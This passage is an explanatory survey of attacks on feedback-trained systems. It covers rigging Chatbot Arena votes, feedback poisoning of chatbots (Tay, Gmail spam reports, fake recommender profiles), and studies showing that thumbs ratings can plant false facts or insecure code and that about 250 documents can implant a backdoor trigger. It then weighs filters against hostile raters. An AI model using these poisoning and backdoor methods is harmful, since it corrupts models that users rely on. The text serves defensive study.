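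A Reddit user claimed to have rigged the live site, but nobody has verified this. The operator replied that attackers may not notice when it filters out their votes. The pseudonymous writer gwern objected in the thread that the operator hadn't said whether it had blocked this attack, even though the user had described it in detail.

### Arena's defenses

Huang and colleagues told Arena about the problem in August 2024 and worked with its developers on defenses. Arena already blocked bots, limited how fast people could vote and looked for suspicious accounts. By January 2025 it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Huang and colleagues estimated that, without defenses, an attack would cost only about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. Logins raise the cost because an attacker needs many accounts. Logins may also change who votes and what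 people ask, since some visitors behave differently when they aren't anonymous. Arena still invites people in its FAQ to vote as often as they like, so its rate limits presumably affect only unusually heavy voters.

Min and colleagues tested three defenses, with mixed results:

- Suspending people who kept skipping contests removed about 80 percent of the gain from voting only on the target. It does little against someone who votes in every contest.
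- Comparing each person's votes with typical voting caught crude rigging but often missed people who mixed in ordinary votes.
- Discarding votes against a model that had more than a 70 percent chance of winning cut the gain from voting in every contest from about 10 places to 6 or 7. This also discards honest upsets, so it would make strong models look stronger than they are.

Huang and colleagues suggest publishing slightly inaccurate scores. Arena could then detect riggers who copy the public ranking to look like normal voters, because they would copy its errors too. Larger errors would catch more riggers but make the ranking less useful. Even so, an attacker with enough money could hire many real people to vote, which Huang and colleagues consider almost impossible to prevent.

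Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. With this weighting, the largest gain from submitting copies of other models fell from 15 places to 8 in their data, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.7 to 2.8. To counter rigging through the choice of prompts, they suggest grouping similar prompts and weighting the groups evenly, much as a company can reweight feedback by topic.

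Publishing the votes lets outsiders check the ranking, but it also gives people trying to rig it the voting history that made Min and colleagues' realistic attack more effective. LMArena promised in its *Chatbot Arena Policy* to share all the votes behind the public ranking from July 2025. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) commits the company only to releasing "a fraction of the data collected", which may or may not include every vote.

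### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A developer can also get a misleadingly high score even when every vote is honest and every prompt is typical. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted 27 versions that Meta had tested this way shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google.

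Each score is partly luck, so the highest of many scores is too high on average. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from that noise. With margins this wide, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true score.

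The size of the effect in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues put the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Both sides have a stake in the argument, because the paper has several authors who work at Cohere, whose models compete on the ranking, and Arena sells evaluations to the companies it ranks.

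New votes remove the luck but not a real advantage with Arena's voters. If voters prefer one of the 27 versions because it is chattier, that version will keep its higher score. Arena considers it good that testing helps developers find their best models, but that is right only if the version its voters prefer is also better for other people.

Singh and colleagues have some evidence that the two can differ. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that a language model judges the responses to ArenaHard's 500 prompts, so the result doesn't show how human voters would react. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that ArenaHard's results closely track Arena's ranking.

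Llama 4 is a clearer case. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that the version Meta entered in the ranking was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta hadn't made this clear enough. Arena then added the publicly downloadable version to the ranking and tightened its rules.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every test result and to cap the number of private versions, for example at three per developer at a time. The current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions and withdraw them. Arena labels the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A developer who wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. These two rules address lucky scores and substituted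 models, but a developer can still choose whichever version Arena's voters like best.

Arena also shares conversations from these private tests with developers to help them improve their models. Arena's voters, and the prompts they choose, can therefore influence how later models behave as well as how they rank.

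## Poisoning a model through ratings and conversation

Rigged votes on Arena change a ranking, and they can also change a model if a developer trains on them. *Feedback poisoning* means supplying ratings or messages to make a later version of a model misbehave. The attacker's aim can be narrow, such as getting a chatbot to give one false answer on a subject that few other users ask about. There are then hardly any honest ratings to outvote.

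What an attacker can achieve depends on which parts of the training data they control. People who talk to a chatbot supply only their side of the conversation. Spammers can write an email and report it as legitimate. Someone with fake accounts on a film site can invent each account's entire rating history. A chatbot user who tries to poison the model through thumbs ratings chooses the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the answer being rated.

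### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman on Twitter and two messaging apps. Within hours Tay was praising Hitler, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Much of what Tay posted wasn't something it had learned, though people often cite it as a chatbot that learned to be racist from its users.

In an article that Zeus News reproduced, The Verge looked through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and found that many of the worst were copies. Tay would repeat a sentence if a user told it to, and people on the message board 4chan shared the trick. A program can obey such a command without any training, and doing so needn't change what it tells the next person. Tay also wrote some offensive tweets without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned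 totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Tay may have picked that up from users, or it may have garbled text that Microsoft used to build it.

Microsoft's own explanations don't settle whether users poisoned Tay. Its first emailed statement, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), said some of Tay's responses were inappropriate "as it learns". A spokesperson quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", which fits copying better than learning. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) apologized and admitted a critical oversight in preparing for this specific attack, but didn't explain whether one user's messages had changed Tay's answers to others, which poisoning would require. The case is therefore good evidence that people will organize to make a chatbot misbehave,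 but it does little to show that they can do so through training.

### False reports to Gmail

Attackers have tried to corrupt the training data of Gmail's spam filter. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen) describes how Google combined clicks on the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons with automatic classification to score each sender's reputation. Mail from senders with very low scores went straight to the spam folder. Google also relied heavily on the clicks as training data for the rules that its learning system inferred.

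Spammers therefore had a reason to click "Not Spam" on their own mail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this in bulk. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't report how much any of them affected the filter.

Such an attack is easier when honest users give little feedback. Many people rarely open their spam folder, so few click "Not Spam" on legitimate messages, and there are few honest clicks to offset the false ones. Missing reports also cause problems in the inbox. Taylor and colleagues warned that if fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, careless sampling could put most of it into the training data as legitimate mail. Google used several rules of thumb to choose examples that avoided this.

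Attackers also use feedback to make legitimate content look bad. In 2017, a group of 4chan users left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its rank in the Google and Apple app stores, according to Bursztein.

An attacker who supplies whole training messages can do more than one who only clicks. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls 1 percent of the training messages can make SpamBayes, another spam filter, useless. In a more focused attack, they stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

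### Fake profiles in recommender systems

An attacker can open accounts on a film recommendation site and give each one a full set of invented ratings. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested this by adding 25, 50 or 100 fake users to data from MovieLens, a site run by their research group. The original data contained about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users.

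In the most effective version of the attack, each fake user gave five stars to 22 target films and rated every other film near its average, with some random variation. This made the fake users resemble many real ones. One of the two recommendation methods predicts your rating of a film from the ratings of the 20 people most similar to you who have rated it, so the resemblance let the fake users influence its predictions. With 100 fake users, its predictions for the target films rose by an average of 1.3 stars. On average, a user's top 40 recommendations contained about 0.5 target films before the attack and about 11 afterwards.

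The other method predicts your rating of a film by averaging your ratings of similar films. Fake users can influence which films count as similar, but they can't add their five-star ratings directly to your average. The same attack raised this method's predictions by about half a star, and the top 40 still contained fewer than one target film on average. So the damage depended far more on the algorithm than on whether the attacker used 25 or 100 accounts.

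The hundred fake accounts were only 1.3 percent of all users, but each of them rated every film, so together they supplied about a quarter of all the ratings. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably still have missed them, because the average prediction error never grew by more than 0.023 stars in any of the 24 experiments.

*The Like Trap* (2026) describes an attack that needs no fake ratings. The attacker publishes 200 posts, in five stages, on a platform that recommends posts similar to those a user has liked. Language models played the users. They liked many posts from the early stages during the first 100 rounds, and posts from the final stage appeared mainly after that. The attacker used other users' likes to lead the recommender from one stage to the next. Real users may be harder to lead than language models.

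### An attack with only prompts and thumbs

Chatbots seem better protected than film sites because users can only approve or disapprove of answers the model has produced, not write their own. Developers have also tended to assume that preference tuning changes a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker is an ordinary user with no access to the company's systems, who chooses prompts and clicks thumbs up or down. The company later tunes the model on those ratings, mixed with other people's.

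The attacker gets the model to produce the desired false statement some of the time, then gives those responses a thumbs up. If the model never produces the statement, there is nothing to reward, and if it always produces it in response to that prompt, a thumbs up can't make it more likely.

A simple calculation shows why the middle works best. Suppose the model has two possible responses to the attacker's prompt and gives the false one with probability $p$. The attacker can reward it in a fraction $p$ of attempts. Early in training, each reward shifts the model's preference between the two responses by an amount proportional to $1-p$, the room left for improvement. On average, the effect of each attempt is therefore proportional to

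$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the model gives the false response half the time, 0.09 at 90 percent, and zero at 100 percent. A thumbs down on the true response follows the same formula, so the attacker can use every attempt.

The attack affects other users only if its effect generalizes beyond the attacker's own prompt, which nobody else will type. Training adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other prompts, so a statement that becomes more likely in one context may also become more likely in similar ones.

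Hilel and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They invented two animals, generated false facts about them and trained the model with KTO, which learns from single thumbs ratings. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10 percent came from the attacker and the rest from UltraFeedback, the public dataset also used in Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation. The researchers then gave the model pairs of statements, one false and one harmless, and recorded which it assigned the higher probability.

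| What the attacker controlled | How often the model preferred the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 5% |
| Prompts and thumbs | 51% |
| Prompts and thumbs, with prompts closer to ordinary questions | 65% |
| Prompts, thumbs and the text of the answers | 97% |

Being unable to write the answers limited the attacker much less than one might expect. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at about 60 percent, close to its original 63.

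That makes the attack hard to notice. Bursztein recommends that a new classifier pass a test on a fixed set of known attacks and normal content before release. Such a test can catch a spam filter that has shifted broadly, but it would catch a false fact about one obscure animal only if it included a question about that animal.

### Free answers, code and other training methods

Chatbot users usually ask open questions rather than asking the chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. The attack on facts mostly failed on open questions. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16 percent of the answers contained the invented facts.

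The two kinds of test can differ this much because the multiple-choice version only measures which statement the model is more likely to produce. Suppose the harmless statement has a 1 in 2,000 chance of appearing, and training raises the chance of the false one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The model switches to the false statement on the multiple-choice test, but 999 of every 1,000 users who ask an open question still won't see it.

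For the free answers, the researchers also had to lower the learning rate and make three passes through the data instead of one, to prevent the model from collapsing. It is therefore unclear whether the models behind the 51 and 65 percent figures would have worked well as chatbots.

In the coding attack, the attacker rewarded programs that connect to a cryptocurrency exchange without checking that the server is genuine, which lets someone on the network intercept the data. After training, 60 percent of open-ended coding answers contained this insecure pattern. This is the most worrying result in the paper because it concerns what a user would actually receive, and a programmer might copy the code without noticing the flaw.

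Insecure code may be easier to plant because it takes only a small change to a program the model would have written anyway, whereas an invented animal requires a whole new answer. But the coding experiment also used a larger dose of poisoned data. In its 2025 version, 2,000 of the 5,000 rated examples (40 percent) came from the attacker, although the paper describes a few hundred ratings as sufficient. The experiment also covered only one flaw in one kind of request.

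The training method also matters. Hilel and colleagues suggest that their attack doesn't depend on any special property of KTO. But when they repeated the basic experiment with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the model preferred the false statement only 11 percent of the time in one test and 5 percent in another, compared with 5 percent before any training. The effect is much weaker than the paper's discussion of DPO implies, and the attack may be a general problem with preference tuning or mostly a problem with KTO at these settings.

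### The number of poisoned examples and their share

A chatbot's large user base would protect it from a single malicious user if an attack had to poison 10 percent of the examples, but it offers little protection if the attack instead needs a fixed number of them.

Hilel and colleagues tested this by mixing poisoned ratings with different amounts of ordinary ones, training 240 models on each mixture. They used four false headlines, including one announcing that US unemployment had jumped to 10.4 percent. With 2,000 ordinary examples, adding 1,000 poisoned ones raised the models' preference for the false headlines from 27 to 85 percent. With 10,000 ordinary examples, adding the same number of poisoned ones raised it from 32 to 73 percent.

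The poisoned share fell from 33 to 9 percent between these two mixtures, while the attacker's gain fell from 58 points to 41. If the gain had fallen in proportion to the share, it would have dropped to 16 points, so dilution helped much less than proportionally. The test may understate the benefit of dilution. The researchers report success rates of 75 to 87 percent with anywhere from 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, so 1,000 was probably more than the attack needed, and an attack with surplus examples can lose some of their effect without becoming much weaker.

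Stronger evidence for a fixed number comes from a study of attacks in which the attacker writes entire training documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Here, a string of characters made the model write gibberish.

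The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and smaller stage of training that turns a model into an assistant. The researchers taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

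The formula that Hardt and colleagues derived for organized groups helps explain this. If nobody else uses the trigger, the formula guarantees success however small the group's share of the data, because documents without the trigger provide no evidence against the backdoor. But the formula assumes that the model learns perfectly from its data, while a real model needs enough examples of the pattern to learn it. That would explain a minimum somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

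This reasoning is much less reassuring for an attacker who wants to change answers to ordinary questions, as in the experiments with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Many people ask a chatbot about US unemployment, and their ratings of correct answers would work against the false headline. The ordinary examples in Hilel and colleagues' dilution test didn't, because they were about unrelated subjects. Zephyr had also already trained on UltraFeedback, so it had little left to learn from those examples. Ten thousand fresh ratings from real users, some of them about the same subject, might have diluted the poison considerably more.

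Further training on clean data may also weaken an attack. When Souly and colleagues continued training on only clean data, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German gradually became less reliable. They didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the full process of making a model into a safe assistant, and earlier research on that point is inconclusive. A company that often retrains on new feedback might remove the effects of an old attack, but it would also give attackers more opportunities to renew it.

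There is also a theoretical reason for caution about a fixed number. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical analysis that found an attacker who adds examples to a preference dataset may need many of them to mislead the model. It also notes that preferences are harder to exploit than the numerical rewards used in other kinds of reinforcement learning. A vote records only which answer won, so its effect on the model's behavior is less direct and harder to predict.

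However, clean data sometimes makes a backdoor stronger. One experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used poisoned lists of numbers meant to make a model answer in German. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never did so, but mixing in clean examples of the same task produced the behavior. The proposed explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, the model can associate the unusual behavior with the task as a whole, whereas clean examples without the trigger show that the behavior depends on the trigger.

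The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated data weakened the backdoor without removing it. For a chatbot, honest ratings on the same subject as the attack should help against a false answer meant for everyone, but they could make a backdoor meant for people who use a particular phrase more effective.

### From experiments to products

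None of the experiments with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings tested a commercial product. If a company trained on its ratings as directly as Hilel and colleagues did, a low response rate would help an attacker. At the rate Han and colleagues reported for Meta AI, a million messages produce about 1,000 hearts. An attacker who rated every answer could supply a tenth of the feedback on that million with 111 messages. For a billion messages, the same share would take 111,000 ratings, which one person couldn't easily produce by hand. But if a few hundred poisoned examples are enough regardless of how much feedback there is, the product with a billion messages is hardly any safer.

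But only the poisoned examples that reach training affect the model. If a company trains on a random 1 percent of its feedback, an attacker would have to submit about 25,000 poisoned ratings to get 250 into training. Under random sampling, the number an attacker must submit again grows with the size of the product, even if a fixed number in training is enough to poison the model. Filters that remove suspicious prompts or limit each account's contribution would make the attack even harder.

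The risk also depends on whether the company trains on the rated answers themselves. KTO does, which is how the attacker's chosen statement enters the training data. Nie and colleagues describe how Meta uses its thumbs-up classifier only to help rank candidate answers. An attacker could still bias that classifier, but ranking can't select a false statement that none of the candidates contains. The insecure code would be a greater danger in such a system, because a model that sometimes makes the mistake on its own would supply candidates for the biased classifier to choose.

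Hilel and colleagues contacted major chatbot providers about the weakness and acknowledge that the providers' private filters may already protect against it. Outsiders can't easily check, since companies publish little about how they select ratings for training. Gmail still offers the clearest public evidence that attackers will put sustained effort into corrupting feedback on a real product. Spammers can quickly tell whether an attack worked by seeing if their next batch of mail reaches the inbox, but someone poisoning a chatbot may have to wait for its next version.

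## Separating hostile raters from honest ones

To keep poisoned ratings out of training, a developer has to decide which users to trust, usually without knowing the right rating for any answer. It can do this by comparing users with one another. Someone who gives false ratings on purpose will probably do so repeatedly, so they will disagree unusually often with what other people's ratings suggest.

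Meta tested this idea with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot it opened to adults in the United States in August 2022. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) had some of the early ratings checked by crowdworkers, who agreed with 70 percent of users' thumbs up and 79 percent of their thumbs down. The disagreements might have come from hostile users or from honest differences of opinion.

### Helpers and trolls

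Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, call honest users helpers and hostile ones trolls. In their main experiment, users label messages as safe or unsafe, and the developer trains a model on the labels. The filter works as follows:

1. Divide the labeled messages into several parts, set one part aside and train a model on the others.
2. Have the model predict the labels in the part set aside. Repeat this for each part, so that every prediction comes from a model that hasn't seen the user's label.
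3. Measure how far each user's labels disagree with the predictions.
4. Remove the suspicious data and train the final model on the rest.

The last step has several versions. The developer can drop every single label that disagrees with its prediction, or drop all the data from any user who disagrees too often. It can also do both, removing the worst users entirely and then the suspicious labels of everyone else. A softer version gives each label a trust score:

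$$\text{score} = \alpha f + (1-\alpha)\,\bar f_{\text{other}}$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the model assigned to the user's label, $\bar f_{\text{other}}$ is the average of $f$ over the same user's other labels, and $\alpha$ sets how much the single label counts. Suppose a user marks an insult as safe, the model gives that label a probability of 0.3, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The score is 0.6 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.25 if they average 0.2. The developer might keep the label in the first case and drop it in the second.

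Ju and colleagues simulated users who each labeled about ten real messages. The trolls among these users gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. The table shows the final model's error rate.

| Method | No trolls | Half the users are trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4% | 31% |
| Remove single labels | 5% | 19% |
| Remove whole users | 6% | 23% |
| Trust score | 4% | 15% |
| Remove whole users, then single labels | 5% | 12% |
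| Remove exactly the troll data | 4% | 8% |

Information about users helped most when combined with information about single labels. Removing all of a user's labels worked less well than removing single labels, partly because a fifth of the trolls' labels were correct. Even with the best method, only 54 percent of the removed examples came from trolls.

The researchers compared the filters only with no trolls and with half the users as trolls. The filter did harm when there were no trolls. In a real product, trolls may be 1 or 5 percent of users, and the filter could still do more harm than they do.

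Every filter also failed against trolls who submitted only unsafe messages in inoffensive language and always marked them safe. The error rate was 21 percent without a filter, and between 21 and 38 percent with one. The data contained no correctly labeled messages of this kind, so the model had nothing to compare the false labels with. A filter would have the same problem with an attacker who poisons a chatbot's answers on a subject nobody else rates.

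### What happened with BlenderBot 3

Ju and colleagues also tried the trust score on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. The score was better at detecting low-quality messages than a method that judged each message separately. But this test didn't include users' ratings of the chatbot.

In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It predicted crowdworkers' verdicts with 80.7 percent accuracy. Removing the ratings of users who often disagreed with the model's predictions raised accuracy to 82.0 percent. Training on 22,928 crowdworker labels instead gave 88.8 percent, and combining those labels with the filtered ratings gave 89.2 percent.

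The filter's small gain may mean that few users rated dishonestly. About a quarter of the conversations contained many messages that a safety classifier had flagged, but Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback in them was probably genuine. People who insult a chatbot can still rate its replies fairly. The test also favored the crowdworkers' labels, because it used only messages on which three crowdworkers had agreed and so counted users with sincere but unusual taste as wrong.

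These are early results from a research chatbot, and developers of today's chatbots have published little evidence on whether similar filters work for them. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes a review of six developers' privacy documents. All six train on users' chats by default, but the review didn't cover how they screen out hostile raters.

### When trolls agree and outnumber everyone else

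Ju and colleagues' filter works only if most labels are right. When half the users are trolls who mislabel 80 percent of messages, 40 percent of all labels are false, and a model can still learn the correct pattern. If 70 percent of users were such trolls, 56 percent of the labels would be false, and the model would learn to label insults as safe. Helpers would then disagree with the model almost every time and trolls only a fifth of the time, so the filter would remove the helpers.

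Giving trusted raters more weight can fail even sooner. In an experiment in *Confident in the Crowd* (2021), a vote weighted by estimated reliability became less accurate than a simple majority vote when about 30 percent of raters were hostile.

No method can always separate hostile raters from honest ones using the ratings alone. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) proves that no learning method can guarantee a good result if half or more of the users may be malicious. If half the users report −1 and the other half report 1, either half could be the honest one, and no single answer is close to both values. The median resists a few extreme reports, but it doesn't help in this case.

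A developer can get past this limit by making an assumption about the honest raters or the messages. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) has several users rate each message and applies latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts items into hidden groups. In the example, each of the six messages has ratings from three of the five users.

| Message | User A | User B | User C | User D | User E |
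|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | – | unsafe | unsafe | – |
| 2 | – | safe | unsafe | – | unsafe |
| 3 | safe | – | – | unsafe | unsafe |
| 4 | unsafe | – | safe | – | safe |
| 5 | – | safe | – | unsafe | unsafe |
| 6 | – | unsafe | safe | safe | – |

A and B never rate the same message, but both always contradict C, D and E. The messages therefore fall into two groups, with 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one and 4 and 6 in the other. The ratings don't show which group is safe. A and B are honest if the larger group is safe, and C, D and E are honest if the smaller one is. Ilagan assumes that most messages are safe, which makes A and B the honest users, even though a majority vote would have gone against them on every message.

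With real data, users are less consistent, so the method estimates how often each user calls the messages in each group unsafe. The probability that a message belongs to group $k$ is then

$$P(k \mid \text{ratings}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j P(\text{rating}_j \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of messages in group $k$ and the product runs over the users $j$ who rated the message. The algorithm alternates between assigning messages to groups and updating its estimates of the users. A troll who reliably gives the wrong label is as informative as a helper, because the method in effect reverses the troll's labels.

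Ilagan simulated 50 users, each of whom rated about 20 of 200 messages. When 90 percent of the users were trolls who flipped 95 percent of their labels, the method was highly accurate and always beat a majority vote. When the trolls labeled at random instead, it was inaccurate and sometimes did worse than a majority vote, because the labels had little consistency to learn from. Ilagan didn't run Ju and colleagues' filter for comparison.

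The method would be hard to use on a chatbot's ordinary ratings. Most answers have only one reader, so the company would have to show people's conversations to other users, which raises privacy concerns. The assumption that most messages are safe also has no equivalent for questions of taste, where users who like long answers and users who like short ones may both be rating honestly.

### Honest minorities can look like trolls

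Suppose 90 of 100 users prefer short answers and 10 prefer detailed ones. A model trained on their ratings will predict that people like short answers, and the 10 will disagree with it most of the time. A filter that removes unusual raters will remove all 10, and the developer will conclude that everyone likes short answers.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) describes the same difficulty when many participants train a model together. An odd contribution may be an attack or may come from a participant with unusual data, and the server can't distinguish the two. The paper proves that this ambiguity leaves an error that further training can't remove.

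In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how often filters make this mistake with paid raters. They used 123 people's judgments of potentially harmful language and 207 crowdworkers' opinions about their work. Earlier researchers had identified the spammers in both datasets, meaning raters who hadn't done the task properly. Three common filters, which scored raters only by their answers, often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers.

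The filters did best when they removed fewer than 5 percent of raters. When they removed more, the average ratings moved further from those of the genuine raters. On the crowdworkers' survey, no filter identified spammers more accurately than a rule of trusting everyone, even though 19 percent of respondents were spammers. Most spammers' answers looked like anyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. If that answer is the most common one, a filter based on agreement will rate them highly.

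These spammers were probably careless rather than hostile, and a coordinated attack might leave clearer traces. But the results are a good reason not to treat disagreement as proof of bad faith. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), reward models are already trained to predict the majority's choice, and developers filter out or give less weight to items on which raters disagree. Removing unusual raters as well would further reduce a minority's influence.

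Developers sometimes have good reasons to leave sincere feedback out of general training. Don-Yehiya and colleagues excluded a request for a vegan pasta recipe, but noted that such feedback could still help personalize answers. A developer that labels the same request as trolling might discard it altogether.

### Account limits and questions with known answers

The developer can limit how many ratings each account contributes to training without judging anyone's opinions. The 10 users who like detailed answers keep their 10 percent share, while a troll who submits a thousand ratings loses most of their influence.

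The protection depends on the cost of opening more accounts. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues estimate in *Gaming Consensus* (2026) that a phone-verified account on the social network X costs about $3 a month to maintain. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments worked with 250 whole documents. If each account could supply one training example, 250 poisoned examples would cost about $750. That would deter a bored user but not a company or a government.

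Developers can also mix in questions they know the answer to, as Fleisig and colleagues suggest. Someone who prefers detailed answers can still recognize that a cup of flour doesn't weigh a kilogram, so such questions can separate unusual taste from false reporting. In *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) prove that, in their model, a manager who personally checks a few items can then select nearly all the good ones with few bad ones, even if most raters are hostile. The number of checks doesn't grow with the number of items. But if the reliable share of raters falls from a half to a quarter, the bound on the ratings needed from each person rises eightfold.

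Their result assumes that items have a quality the manager can judge. If the manager checks matters of taste, the filter will favor people who share the manager's taste. An attacker with a narrow goal could also answer every test question honestly and lie only about the target.

### Agreement between groups that usually disagree

A developer can also keep all the raters and change how it combines their ratings. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the simplest rule of this kind, which scores each item by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 95 percent of one group and 20 percent of another approve of an answer, it scores 20 and loses to an answer that 55 percent of each group approves of. Group size doesn't affect the score, so a troll group can't make an answer win just by having more members.

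The best-known system based on cross-group agreement is Community Notes, in which users of X write short corrections to misleading posts and other users rate them. It replaced majority rule with this approach in March 2022, according to Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, and models the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

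$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The term $\mu$ is how generous raters are in general, and $i_u$ is how generous this rater is. The rater's viewpoint is $f_u$, and the note's slant is $f_n$. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the helpfulness that generosity and shared viewpoint don't explain. It must usually exceed 0.40 for X to display the note.

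Suppose $\mu$ and $i_u$ are both 0.17, and the raters have viewpoints of either −0.5 or 0.5. If everyone rates a note helpful, $i_n$ is $1 - 0.34 = 0.66$, and the note passes. If only one side does, a slant of 1 explains the split, $i_n$ is 0.16, and the note fails. It would fail even if its supporters outnumbered its opponents four to one. (This leaves out a penalty that pulls the estimates toward zero.)

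Requiring agreement across groups makes it hard to get a bad note published but easier to block a good one. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran the public code on simulated ratings. The system drops raters who match the final verdict on fewer than two thirds of their ratings, a filter much like Ju and colleagues'. When about 12 percent of raters always tried to vote down helpful notes, the filter stopped catching them, and no helpful notes were published. If about 20 percent of raters coordinated against notes with one slant, they could suppress all of those notes. When honest raters were biased too, as few as 5 percent could suppress most of them. The share of unhelpful notes that were published barely changed.

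Attackers can also fake agreement by building up accounts that appear to hold opposing views. Using X's historical data, Selvam and colleagues estimated that attackers could push as many as 10.7 percent of notes with below-median scores over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings each, at a cost of about $30 per note. They analyzed only the core formula. As further safeguards, X recalculates scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side.

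In response to this research, X also began comparing each note's overall score with its score based only on ratings that X solicited from contributors. If the two differ too much, X doesn't display the note. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so this check works for the same reason that a random sample corrects selection bias. If X asked 1 percent of users about each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts. The paper doesn't measure how many real attacks the change has stopped, and four of its authors work on Community Notes at X.

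Adapting this approach to chatbots would be difficult. Selvam and colleagues had about 69 ratings per note, while a typical chatbot answer has one reader. Community Notes also places everyone on a single scale, which usually corresponds to politics, so it may overlook a minority that differs in some other way. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) adds that small language communities may never supply raters from both sides. Even a minority that the algorithm recognizes gains only the power to block what it dislikes. If only vegans want vegan recipes, a rule that requires everyone's approval won't select those recipes.

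### Honest raters can still be unrepresentative

In the earlier example of selection bias, every click was honest, but the satisfaction rate estimated from them was 33 percent instead of 80. A perfect filter for bad faith would not have corrected this error, because it would have had no clicks to remove.

An imperfect filter could make the estimate worse. Two thirds of the clicks were thumbs down. If the model couldn't distinguish good answers from bad ones, it would predict a thumbs down for all of them, and satisfied users would seem to be the unreliable raters. Removing them would push the estimate from 33 percent toward zero.

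Filtering out dishonest raters also requires several ratings from each person, and most chatbot users rarely rate anything. If the developer accepts ratings from people with no track record, an attacker can spread false ratings across many new accounts. If the developer excludes those ratings, frequent raters will make up even more of the data, and reweighting for non-response can't restore the views of people whose ratings were thrown away.

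## Feedback loops in recommender systems

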